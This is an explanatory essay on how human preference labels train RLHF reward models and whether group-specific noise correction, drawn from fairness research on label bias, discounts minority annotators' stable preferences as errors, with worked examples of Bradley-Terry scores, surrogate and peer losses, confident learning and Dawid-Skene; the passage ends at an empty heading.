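# Whether group-specific noise correction erases minority preferences in learned rewards

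## How human judgements become a reward, and where error rates enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements. Human annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. A reward model, usually itself a language model, learns from many such choices to score any response. Developers then use these scores to train the AI system that the public uses. Annotators sometimes make mistakes, and one remedy is to estimate how often each group of annotators (people over 60, say, or non-native speakers of English) gives the wrong label, and correct for it. Researchers disagree about whether this corrects errors or removes the preferences of groups who want something different.

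Christiano, Leike and colleagues scaled the method up to modern neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Their contractors compared clips, one or two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. Developers still use human choices. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the jobs the company gives to paid workers. However, the balance between human and AI-generated preference data in the latest models is unknown, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

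### One comparison, from choice to trained system

A statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, and another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer. The training set records the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one, but not the annotator's reasons, and usually not how strong the preference was. Lambert notes that even when annotators mark their choice on an eight-point scale, developers reduce it to a binary signal for training.

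The link between choices and scores is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two responses, and the right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 2.0 and the Zuma answer 1.0. The difference is 1, e^−1 is about 0.37, and the predicted probability that an annotator prefers the Ramaphosa answer is 1/1.37, or 73%. Equal scores would give 50%, and a gap of 3 would give 95%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to both scores would not change it.

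Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices more probable. Each label acts with a force equal to one minus the probability the model had given to that choice. In the example, a label for Ramaphosa widens the gap with a force of 0.27, while a label for Zuma would narrow it with a force of 0.73. Surprising labels therefore have the most force, and Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* that the labels on mislabelled pairs are often surprising.

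In the last step, the AI system writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. In the ideal result given by Liu and colleagues, training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(r/τ), where r is the response's reward and τ is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If τ = 0.5 and the system began by giving both answers equally often, a reward gap of 1 in favour of the Ramaphosa answer makes the system give it about 7.4 times as often as the other. The size of the gap therefore affects behaviour even when the ranking stays the same.

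InstructGPT's reward model learned from about 33,000 prompts. Some 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Most comparisons had only one labeller, to save money. Ouyang and colleagues found that when two contractors labelled the same comparison, they agreed about 73% of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier project on summaries, reports 72% agreement, ranging from about 65% to 85% depending on the annotator and the difficulty of the pair. Two annotators therefore disagree on roughly one comparison in four, and the dispute over correction is largely about how much of that disagreement is error and how much reflects different preferences.

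### Flip rates and confusion matrices

Label noise means recorded labels that differ from the true ones. The flip rate, η, is the probability that a label is reversed. The Bradley-Terry formula already allows for some disagreement. At a reward gap of 1, it predicts that 27% of choices will favour the lower-reward option even if nobody makes a mistake. This disagreement shrinks as the gap grows, but people misclick even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random. Half of random answers are correct by chance, so this is equivalent to a flip rate of 5% for every person and every pair.

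Wang and colleagues write the general version as a mixture. If p is the true probability of preferring A, the labels will favour A with probability

(1 − η) × p + η × (1 − p)

With p at 73% and a flip rate η of 20%, only 64% of the labels favour A. A reward model trained on these uncorrected labels learns a gap of 0.57 instead of the true gap of 1, and the final system favours the better answer by about 3 to 1 instead of 7.4 to 1. The correction subtracts η from the observed share and divides by 1 − 2η, which gives (0.64 − 0.20)/0.60, or 73% again. Nobody observes η directly, so Wang and colleagues treat it as a setting to tune. They cite an estimate that between 20% and 40% of the pairs in real preference datasets are noisy.

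Their training formula has the same effect on individual labels, because it reduces the influence of labels that contradict the current scores. A group-specific version would use a separate error rate for each annotator group, so contradicting labels would count less when they came from a group with a higher estimated rate. Suppose one group's estimated rate is 5% and another's is 30%. A label that contradicts a reward gap of 1 pushes against it with a force of 0.73 without correction, 0.61 if it comes from the 5% group, and 0.19 if it comes from the 30% group.

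A single rate treats errors in both directions as equally common. A confusion matrix drops that restriction by counting them separately. Here is an invented one for an annotator group that has judged 200 pairs:

| | Group marks the first response | Group marks the second response |
|---|---|---|
| First response truly better (100 pairs) | 90 | 10 |
| Second response truly better (100 pairs) | 30 | 70 |

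This group's flip rate is 10% when the first response is truly better and 30% when the second is, perhaps because its members tend to pick whatever they read first. If the group marks the first response as better in 60 of 100 new pairs, the matrix implies that the first response is truly better in only 50 of them (0.9 × 50 + 0.3 × 50 = 60). The hard part is establishing which response is "truly" better, as the left-hand column requires. Those answers may come from experts, from a majority of annotators, or from an algorithm that estimates the truth and the error rates together.

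Developers commonly test such methods by deliberately corrupting a dataset. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the usual protocol, which is to pick a fixed share of pairs at random and swap the preferred and rejected responses. The swaps are meant to represent annotations that are "noisy, subjective, or contradictory". They represent carelessness well enough but subjectivity poorly, because a person with different tastes departs from the majority on particular kinds of pair, while random swaps follow no pattern. A method can therefore pass this test without showing what it would do to a minority's preferences. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, get somewhat closer to real annotation. They separate what a person intends from a later stage in which outside factors reverse the label, and they let the chance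 of reversal vary from pair to pair.

### Slips, misreadings and different preferences

Under OpenAI's rules for InstructGPT, contractors were to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, even where a request might lead to harm, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Imagine three contractors who, during the training stage, all mark down the more helpful answer to a risky request. Anna hit the wrong button, so her label is a slip, meaning one she would not give again. Ben thinks the evaluation rules already apply, and he will mark such answers down every time until someone corrects him. Carla knows the rules and thinks both answers help equally, but she finds the tone of the one she marked down condescending.

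Asking all three again exposes Anna's slip, because she will change her answer. This test is slightly unreliable, since preferences drift during and after labelling, as RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* notes, and a different answer may reflect a real change in preference. Ben and Carla will both repeat their answers, so both show stable disagreement. Only a clear explanation of the rules distinguishes them, because Ben will then change his label and Carla will not. InstructGPT's data allow neither check, because most comparisons have a single label.

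Researchers define "noise" differently. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, define it as unwanted variation that obscures the true label. Their definition covers both Anna and Ben, as cases of inattention and unclear guidelines. They count disagreement that comes from personal beliefs and experience as signal, which they say researchers should keep. Wang and colleagues trace noise to missing expertise, carelessness and "social bias". Including social bias is awkward because one person's social bias may be another's sincere belief, and a flip rate can't distinguish the two.

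Kraus and Kroll sort tasks by whether a true label exists. Counting how often the name Susan occurs in a document has one right answer, and so does naming the president of South Africa. Identifying sexist language draws on the annotator's own background, and they expect a range of answers with no single correct one. Most preference data are closer to this second kind. In InstructGPT's reward-model data, open-ended writing made up 45.6% of the prompts and brainstorming 11.2%, against 2.6% for questions to be answered from a supplied text. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI project, found significant disagreement even between annotators who understood the task in the same way and were trying to be consistent. Disagreeing with colleagues also doesn't make a person's labels worthless. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that leaving out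 the workers with the poorest agreement did not improve the reward model.

### The person judged and the person judging

Correcting labels group by group predates its use on preference data. In research on algorithmic fairness, the group is mostly that of the person the label describes, called the subject group. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, give the example of drug offences in the United States. People of all races use and sell illegal drugs at similar rates, yet prisons in some states have admitted Black men on drug charges at twenty to fifty times the rate of white men. Prison records used as labels for drug offending therefore have errors that depend heavily on race. In one of the paper's toy datasets, the labels for group A are clean, while in group B 70% of the people whose true label is negative are labelled positive. Whether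 a person sold drugs is a matter of fact, and a good correction moves the label towards that fact, which benefits members of the wronged group.

With preference data, we also have to consider the annotator group, meaning the group of the person who judges. Suppose someone asks whether to move an ageing mother into a care home. One response emphasises the duty to look after parents at home, and the other emphasises the asker's own health and job. If annotators over 60 reliably choose the first and annotators under 30 reliably choose the second, this is a contested comparison. Unlike in the drug sale example, no underlying fact determines which label is correct. If younger annotators are in the majority and the method treats the majority's answer as true, it assigns the older ones a high error rate on such pairs. The same formula that corrected a false record about one group then discounts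 the older annotators' judgement much as it would discount carelessness.

Some differences between annotator groups still reflect error rather than taste. Non-native speakers of English may miss an idiom in a prompt, and it would then be fair to assign them a higher error rate. Both senses of "group" can also apply to a single label, as when women judge a text about women. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that developers might want to give more weight to annotators from a minority when a text disproportionately affects that minority.

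### What counts as erasure

Erasure is the loss of a group's stable preference from the learned reward, relative to the reward that would be learned from the uncorrected data. Removing slips like Anna's or misreadings like Ben's is therefore not erasure. A researcher could measure erasure by training two reward models on the same labels, one with the correction and one without, and comparing the reward gaps they assign to contested comparisons. Erasure can occur even when the ranking stays the same. If the majority's favourite was already ahead and the correction widens its lead, the minority's preference has less influence on the trained system.

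The choice of baseline matters because an ordinary reward model favours the majority's preferences even before anyone estimates an error rate. It gives each response one score for everybody, and Liu and colleagues observe that the Bradley-Terry formula behind it implicitly assumes that all annotators share the same preference mechanism. Erasure here means only the further loss to minorities that the correction causes. People who think each group should have its own reward will find this baseline lenient, because it doesn't count what minorities lose under the ordinary model.

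Researchers take four broad positions on group-specific noise correction. Supporters argue that groups and individual annotators differ in how often they err, and that reward models should account for this. Critics reply that such methods rest on the single-truth assumption, that each item has one label that is correct for all annotators, and so treat a preference that a group shares as an error. Others doubt that many of the recorded choices express preferences at all. Still others would drop the single-truth assumption and train a group-conditional reward model, which scores the same response differently for each annotator group.

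## The case for correcting each group's labels separately

The strongest argument for group-specific correction comes from research on algorithmic fairness, where labels describe people and a wrong one can deny someone a loan or a diagnosis. Wang and colleagues, whose example of unequal records is drug offences, also cite evidence that women and people on low incomes often receive less accurate diagnoses of cancer and other illnesses than men do. *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2023) gives the example of crowd workers who disproportionately label Twitter posts in African American English as toxic, although speakers of that dialect do not read them that way. Ordinary training neglects the group with the worse labels, so developers who don't adjust for label quality are not being neutral, though they may think they are.

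Suppose random noise flips a share η of all labels. A classifier (a model that sorts cases into two classes) with true error rate E will disagree with the recorded labels at a rate of η + (1 − 2η)E. If η is 20%, a classifier that errs on 10% of cases disagrees with 26% of the labels, and one that errs on 20% disagrees with 32%, so the more accurate classifier still matches more of the labels. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains that random noise of this kind preserves the expected ordering of candidate models, so training can still find the best one.

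Unequal flip rates remove that guarantee. Suppose two groups are the same size, and all labels are correct in the first but 30% are wrong in the second. Model 1 errs on 10% of cases in both groups. Model 2 errs on 5% in the first group and 16% in the second, which makes it slightly worse overall (10.5%). Measured against the recorded labels, however, Model 1 appears to err on 22% of cases and Model 2 on only 20.7%. Training therefore picks Model 2, which makes more mistakes in the second group, because each mistake there counts only 0.4 times (1 − 2 × 0.3) as much as a mistake in the first.

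### A classifier that only looks fair

Wang, Liu and Levy give every group z two flip rates:

ε⁺ = P(recorded label is negative, given that the true label is positive and the person is in group z)

ε⁻ = P(recorded label is positive, given that the true label is negative and the person is in group z)

They assume that these rates are constant within a group, so two women with the same true diagnosis have the same chance of a wrong record, whatever else differs between them.

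Many developers try to make classifiers fair by adding a constraint to training. One common constraint, equal opportunity, requires every group to have the same true positive rate, which is the share of truly positive people the classifier marks positive. Equalised odds also requires the same false positive rate, the share of truly negative people it marks positive. Developers can only check either constraint against recorded labels, and Wang and colleagues built a small example in which this check gives a misleading result. People in the example have two yes-or-no features, so there are four types. Group A's labels are all correct, and a quarter of group B's are wrong.

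| Type | Group A: true label | Group A: recorded + / − | Group B: true label | Group B: recorded + / − | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | 0 / 100 | − | 75 / 225 | − |
| 2 | − | 0 / 100 | + | 75 / 25 | + |
| 3 | + | 100 / 0 | + | 75 / 25 | − |
| 4 | + | 100 / 0 | + | 75 / 25 | + |

On the recorded labels, the classifier finds 100 of the 200 positives in group A and 150 of the 300 in group B, so both groups have a true positive rate of 50%. On the true labels, group A's rate is still 50%, but group B's is 67%, because the classifier finds the 200 people of types 2 and 4 among 300 true positives. The check went wrong because 75 of group B's recorded positives are type 1 people who are actually negative, and each time the classifier correctly rejects one, it counts as a miss on the recorded labels.

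The constraint can also hurt people whose labels were correct. In the toy dataset where 70% of group B's negatives carry a positive label, enforcing equal true positive rates cuts accuracy in the correctly labelled group A from 100% to 50%. Wang, Liu and Levy found a milder effect on Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income. They flipped 30% of the women's labels, left the men's unchanged and enforced equal true positive rates. Accuracy for men fell from 80.4% to 73.0%, and their false positive rate rose from 47% to 84%.

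The general result is their Theorem 3. If a classifier satisfies equalised odds on the recorded labels, then

true gap between groups = |recorded TPR − recorded FPR| × |difference in ε⁺|

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, and the gap is in true positive rates. (The gap in false positive rates follows the same formula with ε⁻.) Suppose the recorded rates are 80% and 20% in both groups, and ε⁺ is 5% in one group and 30% in the other. The hidden gap is 0.6 × 0.25, or 15 percentage points. It vanishes when the flip rates are equal, and it widens as the classifier gets better at reproducing the recorded labels.

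### The independence assumption in Lemma 1

The theorem rests on a formula that the paper calls Lemma 1:

true TPR = (1 − ε⁺) × recorded TPR + ε⁺ × recorded FPR

This holds only if the classifier's answer is independent of the true label given the recorded label. Assuming constant flip rates is different, because it means that the recorded label is independent of a person's features given the true label. The two assumptions are easy to confuse because they condition on different labels. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) distinguishes them by using one matrix for the probability of a recorded label given the true label and another for the probability of a true label given the recorded label.

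Wang, Liu and Levy justify their step by noting that the classifier learns only from recorded labels. But a person's features can still carry information about the true label that the recorded label lacks, as they do in the paper's own example. Among group B's 300 recorded positives, the classifier accepts two thirds of those who are truly positive and none of those who are truly negative. Lemma 1 gives group B a true positive rate of 42%, below group A's, but a direct count gives 67%, well above group A's.

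Under constant flip rates, there is still a hidden gap between groups that grows with the difference in their flip rates, but the theorem's figures no longer hold. Suppose half the people in each of two groups are truly positive, the flip rates are 5% in the first group and 30% in the second in both directions, and a classifier has a recorded TPR of 60% and a recorded FPR of 40% in each group. Theorem 3 gives true positive rates of 59% for the first group and 54% for the second, while constant flip rates give 61% and 75%. The gap is then nearly three times as large and favours the second group instead of the first. Anyone who uses the theorem to decide which group needs help should first check which assumption fits the data.

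### Correcting the loss

Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the classifier's answers fit the labels. Wang and colleagues replace it with a surrogate loss, adapted from Natarajan and colleagues (2013), that is calculated from the noisy labels but on average equals the loss the correct labels would give.

Let L₊ be the loss a given answer would incur if the person were truly positive, and L₋ the loss if truly negative. We need two new numbers, a for people with a positive record and b for people with a negative one. A truly positive person has a positive record with probability 1 − ε⁺ and a negative one with probability ε⁺, and the average has to come out at L₊. The same reasoning for truly negative people gives a second equation:

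(1 − ε⁺) a + ε⁺ b = L₊

ε⁻ a + (1 − ε⁻) b = L₋

Solving the pair gives the surrogate loss:

a = [(1 − ε⁻) L₊ − ε⁺ L₋] / (1 − ε⁺ − ε⁻)

b = [(1 − ε⁺) L₋ − ε⁻ L₊] / (1 − ε⁺ − ε⁻)

(The published version of the second formula has a misprint in the denominator, which subtracts ε⁺ twice.)

In this example, ε⁺ = 30%, ε⁻ = 10%, and the classifier answers "positive" for everyone. A wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer has a loss of 0, so L₊ = 0 and L₋ = 1. The formulas give a = −0.5 and b = 1.17. Among 100 truly positive people, 70 have positive records and contribute −35, while 30 have negative records and contribute +35. The total is zero, which is correct because the classifier was right about all of them. Among 100 truly negative people, 10 have positive records and contribute −5, while 90 have negative records and contribute +105. The total is 100, which is also correct because the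 classifier was wrong about all of them. The corrected loss is "unbiased" in the sense that it is right on average, even though it is wrong for each person.

This depends on knowing the flip rates, and small errors in them can change the correction a lot because the formulas divide by one minus the sum of the two rates. When the rates add up to 90%, the divisor is 0.10. Underestimating one of them by five points raises the divisor to 0.15 and shrinks the correction by about a third.

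The surrogate loss needs two rates per group. The other method needs only one number and builds on *Peer Loss Functions*, in which Liu and Guo (2019) set out to learn from noisy labels without specifying noise rates. Their peer loss takes the usual loss on a person and subtracts the loss from pairing a random person's prediction with another random person's label. A classifier that calls everyone positive gains nothing from this, because it fits the random pairs as well as the real ones. Flipped labels multiply the expected peer loss by Δ = 1 − ε⁺ − ε⁻. If everyone has the same Δ, the same classifier still has the lowest expected loss.

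When one group's labels are noisier than another's, that group counts for less, so Wang, Liu and Levy divide each group's peer loss by its own Δ. Suppose a classifier is perfect and a group has equal numbers of truly positive and truly negative examples, whose labels are flipped at rates of 30% and 10%. The classifier disagrees with 20% of the group's noisy labels and 50% of the randomly paired ones, so its peer loss is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. Dividing by Δ = 0.6 gives −0.5, the same as in a group with perfect labels. When the classes are unbalanced, the subtracted term needs its own weight, which Wang, Liu and Levy tuned on held-out data.

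### How confident learning estimates the rates

Developers don't know the flip rates and have to estimate them. Wang, Liu and Levy do this separately for each group with confident learning, a method from Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang's *Confident Learning* (2019) that treats a label as suspect when a model predicts a different label with high confidence. Here is how it would work for an invented group of 1,000 people, 400 with positive records and 600 with negative ones.

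1. Train a classifier on the recorded labels and have it predict, for each person, the probability of being positive. Northcutt and colleagues use predictions for people whom the model did not see in training.
2. Set a threshold for each class. Among people with positive records, the average predicted probability of "positive" is, say, 0.7. Among people with negative records, the average for "negative" is 0.8.
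3. Count the people who clear a threshold. Of the 600 with negative records, 400 clear the negative threshold and 100 clear the positive one. Those 100 count as positives with a wrong record. Of the 400 with positive records, 270 clear the positive threshold and 30 the negative one.
4. Scale the counts up to include people who cleared neither threshold. The 600 negative records become 480 true negatives and 120 true positives, and the 400 positive records become 360 true positives and 40 true negatives.
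5. Read off the rates. Of 480 true positives, 120 have the wrong record, so ε⁺ is 25%. Of 520 true negatives, 40 do, so ε⁻ is about 8%.

The method uses the classifier's confidence in place of true labels, which nobody looks up, and the classifier learned from the same records it checks. Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the predicted probabilities, the method finds label errors exactly. They also assume that the chance of a label being flipped depends only on the true class. This is reasonable for their example of photographs, where annotators are more likely to mislabel a leopard as a jaguar than as a bathtub.

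### What the experiments found

Wang, Liu and Levy could not get real datasets with known label errors, so they added errors to five existing ones: Adult, German (credit risk), Law (law students), and Arrest and Violent, which both come from records of defendants scored by COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending. They kept a fifth of each dataset untouched for testing and flipped labels in the rest at high rates. On Adult, 45% of women's negative labels and 55% of men's positive ones were wrong. All the classifiers had to satisfy equalised odds within a small tolerance. The table gives accuracy, then fairness violation (the largest gap between groups in true or false positive rates), both in percent and averaged over five runs.

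| Dataset (number of groups) | Original labels | Flipped, no correction | Surrogate loss, true rates | Surrogate loss, estimated rates | Peer loss, true rates | Peer loss, estimated rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (2) | 83.8 / 0.5 | 76.1 / 8.4 | 81.2 / 1.5 | 76.0 / 1.4 | 77.0 / 1.2 | 75.1 / 1.7 |
| Arrest (2) | 65.2 / 2.3 | 60.7 / 3.0 | 61.7 / 0.5 | 62.3 / 0.4 | 63.8 / 1.8 | 65.3 / 1.1 |
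| Arrest (4) | 66.0 / 5.9 | 53.7 / 12.9 | 65.7 / 0.9 | 58.8 / 2.5 | 60.3 / 1.4 | 57.6 / 1.4 |
| Violent (4) | 60.2 / 0.4 | 52.2 / 7.2 | 53.1 / 4.8 | 55.4 / 7.8 | 55.6 / 2.1 | 52.7 / 0.7 |
| German (2) | 74.5 / 0.7 | 70.5 / 2.7 | 68.5 / 11.8 | 71.5 / 11.1 | 70.0 / 0.0 | 70.5 / 1.6 |
| Law (2) | 90.7 / 0.6 | 90.2 / 2.7 | 90.3 / 0.4 | 89.9 / 2.0 | 90.3 / 0.0 | 90.3 / 0.6 |

The results with estimated rates matter most, since a developer would never have the true ones. With estimated rates, the peer loss reduced unfairness in all six tests and the surrogate loss in four. The surrogate loss did badly on German, which has only 1,000 people. The gains in accuracy are less convincing. On Adult, both methods with estimated rates were slightly less accurate than no correction, and accuracy varied by several points from run to run. A low fairness violation also doesn't prove that a classifier is good,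 because one that gives everybody the same answer has a violation of zero.

The benefit also depends on how noisy the labels are. In a further test on Adult, only women's labels were flipped, equally in both directions. The surrogate loss cut the violation from 5.1 to 1.1 points at a flip rate of 40%, but raised it from 3.9 to 5.2 points at 10%.

They then ran both methods on the original labels, with no noise added. On Adult, the surrogate loss reduced accuracy from 83.76% to 76.97% and raised the violation from 0.47 to 3.51 points. With the peer loss, accuracy fell less, to 81.20%, but the violation rose about as much, to 3.76 points. If Adult's original labels were sound, correcting errors that weren't there lowered accuracy almost as much as the heavy label flipping in the main experiment, which had reduced it to 76.1%. On Arrest, the violation fell from 4.46 to 2.90 points with the surrogate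 loss and to 1.85 with the peer loss, while accuracy dropped slightly. Wang, Liu and Levy suggest that Arrest may contain more human bias. That is plausible, but they measured the improvement against the same arrest records, so it can't show that the corrected classifier is better at predicting who actually offended.

The paper warns that "improperly attempting to correct otherwise accurate labels" may produce classifiers that make inequality worse. It also discourages using the method merely to make a model look fairer. For a developer, the Adult result is the most worrying one in the paper, because confident learning reported errors in every case and gave no signal that correction should be skipped in this one.

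### Other ways to handle biased labels

Label bias can sometimes be corrected without estimating flip rates. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) study a one-sided error in which some qualified members of a disadvantaged group are labelled negative. They prove that the equal opportunity constraint alone can recover the best classifier. Suppose a classifier accepts 90 of 100 qualified people, and half of the 100 are wrongly labelled negative. It accepts about 45 of the 50 who are still labelled positive, so its measured true positive rate is still about 90%. Equalised odds fails in the same setting because the roughly 45 mislabelled people the classifier accepts count as false positives.

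The proof requires both groups to have the same share of qualified people and the disadvantaged group to be fairly small. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to arbitrary data distributions, provided that the best classifier is fair and robust. The direction of the errors also matters. In the toy dataset where requiring equal true positive rates halved group A's accuracy, negatives had been mislabeled as positives, the direction that corrupts a true positive rate. A developer who relies on the constraint therefore needs to know which kind of error the labels contain, though not how many labels are wrong.

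In *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, Jiang and Nachum (2019) reweight the training examples instead of changing their labels. They assume the labeller tries to be accurate but is biased against some groups. Their algorithm trains a classifier and, if a group receives too few positive answers, gives that group's positive examples more weight, then repeats. As a test, they changed 20% of the labels in a set of handwritten digits to "2". Reweighting raised accuracy from 88.2% to 96.2%, compared with 97.9% when training on the true labels. But they had to supply the information that 10% of the digits should be 2s. In the fairness setting, the method instead assumes that the true labels satisfy the chosen fairness criterion. If that criterion is equal rates of positive answers and the groups' true rates differ, the method will correct for a real difference as if it were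 bias.

A more cautious approach is to leave the labels uncorrected and calculate how much error it would take to change the conclusion. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, did this for COMPAS, a tool that predicts rearrest although the public cares about reoffending. In the arrest records, a given score means the same risk for Black and white defendants. They calculated that 20 white defendants who reoffended without being caught would be enough to overturn that finding, if all 20 had a score of 8. Because this approach assumes so little, its results can be imprecise. If 12% of white defendants were uncaught reoffenders, a standard measure of the tool's accuracy for white defendants could be anywhere from 0.51, close to guessing, to 0.84.

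Li and colleagues come closest to testing separate correction on real errors. They train a separate model for each group targeted by the posts, then use confident learning to delete suspect labels. Each post in their hate speech data has an ordinary label from a single question and a better one built from eight, so they did not need to inject noise. For posts aimed at young adults and at older people, the separate models caught significantly more of the wrong labels than ordinary confident learning, with about the same share of false alarms.

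Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly makes the assumptions more explicit or looks for ways around them. *GFLC* (2025) adds another method to this family, using a graph of the data to correct group-dependent errors. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) lets a developer write a probabilistic model of how they suspect the true labels became the recorded ones, so others can at least dispute it. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) object that both reweighting and group-specific losses need strong assumptions about how bias enters the labels, so they change the model's inputs instead. They tested this on 1,112 applications to a master's programme, adding points to men's scores and subtracting points from women's. Models given the full text could infer an applicant's gender almost perfectly, and with the largest bias they admitted almost no women. Models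 given only scores on hundreds of expert-written criteria reduced the disparity and chose a better cohort.

Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, apply confident learning to outlines that annotators draw around objects such as skin lesions. Some outlines are tight and others loose, and the style can vary with the patient's skin tone. Their correction needs a reference group with cleaner labels, and then draws every outline in that group's style. When nobody knows which group has cleaner labels, they pick the group that the model fits most easily early in training, though they admit that this group may just have easier images. They add that the estimated error rates are only proxies without independently verified outlines.

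### A true label apart from the labellers

All of these methods assume that each example has a true label, whether or not it was recorded correctly. Northcutt and colleagues state this assumption directly, and Jiang and Nachum assume that an unknown, unbiased function assigns the true labels. The assumption is easy to accept for Adult and COMPAS, because a person either earned more than $50,000 or didn't, and a defendant either reoffended or didn't. In these datasets, a flip rate therefore measures how often the recorded label is wrong, and correcting for it helps the people harmed by those errors.

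Even within this literature, the truth that labels are checked against is sometimes another human judgement. Isley and colleagues treat the admissions officers' actual scores as the truth, while acknowledging that these may be biased too. Li and colleagues take their better hate speech label from annotators who answered more detailed questions, after the dataset's creators had removed inconsistent raters. And when crowd workers mislabel posts in African American English, their labels are wrong because they conflict with how speakers of the dialect understand those posts.

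Applying the method to preference data means attaching the flip rates to annotator groups instead of subject groups, as models of annotator error do. The formulas above would stay the same, but they would still require a true label for each comparison. In a contested comparison such as the one about the care home, somebody would have to decide which response is truly better before defining a flip rate for annotators over 60.

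## The case for estimating how reliable annotators are

Researchers who work with crowdsourced data (labels from many people, usually paid online workers) can estimate error rates without first deciding which response is better. If several people label the same items, researchers can compare the labels to estimate both the likely truth and each person's error rate. Someone who usually agrees with the best available guess is probably reliable, so their labels are probably right. The error rates could then be used in a correction such as the surrogate loss, but most crowdsourcing methods use them to infer the true labels directly.

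The simplest alternative is a majority vote, which gives careful and careless annotators the same influence. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, describe an annotator who picks the first of two labels 90% of the time, regardless of the item. Those labels contain no information, but a majority vote counts them in full, which is why many projects run spam filters such as MACE. Majority voting also wastes the labels of an annotator who is always wrong, because anyone who knew this could reverse them to get the right ones.

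Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, compare majority voting with the best-known method of estimating reliability, Dawid-Skene, on labels from Amazon Mechanical Turk workers:

| Task | Items | Annotators | Wrong labels, majority vote | Wrong labels, Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this document relevant to the search? | 19,033 | 762 | 34.85% | 30.02% |
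| Which species is this bird? | 108 | 39 | 21.29% | 12.03% |
| Does one sentence follow from the other? | 800 | 164 | 10.31% | 7.25% |

An expert could check most of these answers, so these are real gains in accuracy. But a method with the wrong assumptions about annotators can do worse than a vote. KOS, which assumes each annotator is either always right or guessing, got 39.75% of the sentence pairs wrong.

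### Two rounds of Dawid-Skene

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, devised their method for patient records, where nobody may know the patient's "true" response. It works like this:

1. Guess the true label of each item, usually from the share of votes.
2. Treat those guesses as correct, and estimate each annotator's confusion matrix and how common each answer is.
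3. Use the matrices to recalculate the probability of each answer for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

In this invented example, three annotators compare five pairs of responses, and Eve skips the last pair. The percentages give the probability that the first response is truly better.

| Pair | Dan | Eve | Finn | Starting guess | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
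| 1 | first | first | first | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| 2 | first | first | second | 67% | 89% | 98% |
| 3 | second | second | second | 0% | 2% | under 1% |
| 4 | second | second | first | 33% | 7% | under 1% |
| 5 | first | – | second | 50% | 62% | 82% |

The starting guesses add up to 2.5 pairs in which the first response is better (1 + 0.67 + 0 + 0.33 + 0.5). Dan chose the first response in pairs 1, 2 and 5, which account for 2.17 of those 2.5, so his estimated accuracy when the first response is better is 87%. The same calculation gives everyone's confusion matrix:

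| | Dan | Eve | Finn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: right when the first is better | 87% | 83% | 53% |
| Round 1: right when the second is better | 67% | 83% | 73% |
| Round 2: right when the first is better | 96% | 95% | 40% |
| Round 2: right when the second is better | 78% | 93% | 60% |

A majority vote can't decide pair 5, where Dan and Finn disagree. If the first response is better, the chance of seeing these two labels is 0.87 × 0.47, or 0.40. If the second is better, it is 0.33 × 0.73, or 0.24. The probability that the first response is better is therefore 0.40/(0.40 + 0.24), or 62%. By round 2, Finn's estimated chance of picking the first response is about 40% whichever one is better, so his label carries no information and the result for pair 5 depends almost entirely on Dan's.

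The calculation discounted Finn's label on pair 5 because he had disagreed with the others on pairs 2 and 4. It does not depend on why he disagreed, so a lasting preference for a different kind of answer would have reduced his influence as much as random clicking.

The method can also overrule a majority. In a numerical example from Passonneau and Carpenter, two annotators choose category 1 and a third, more reliable annotator chooses category 2, and the model gives category 1 a probability of 11%. This is partly because the example assumes that category 2 is four times as common as category 1. If both were equally common, category 1 would still be less likely, with a probability of 34%.

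Ibrahim and colleagues describe a version for preference data. It assumes that each pair has a true preference, which annotator m reports correctly with probability w_m. Each annotator therefore has their own flip rate, 1 − w_m.

### What the estimates depend on

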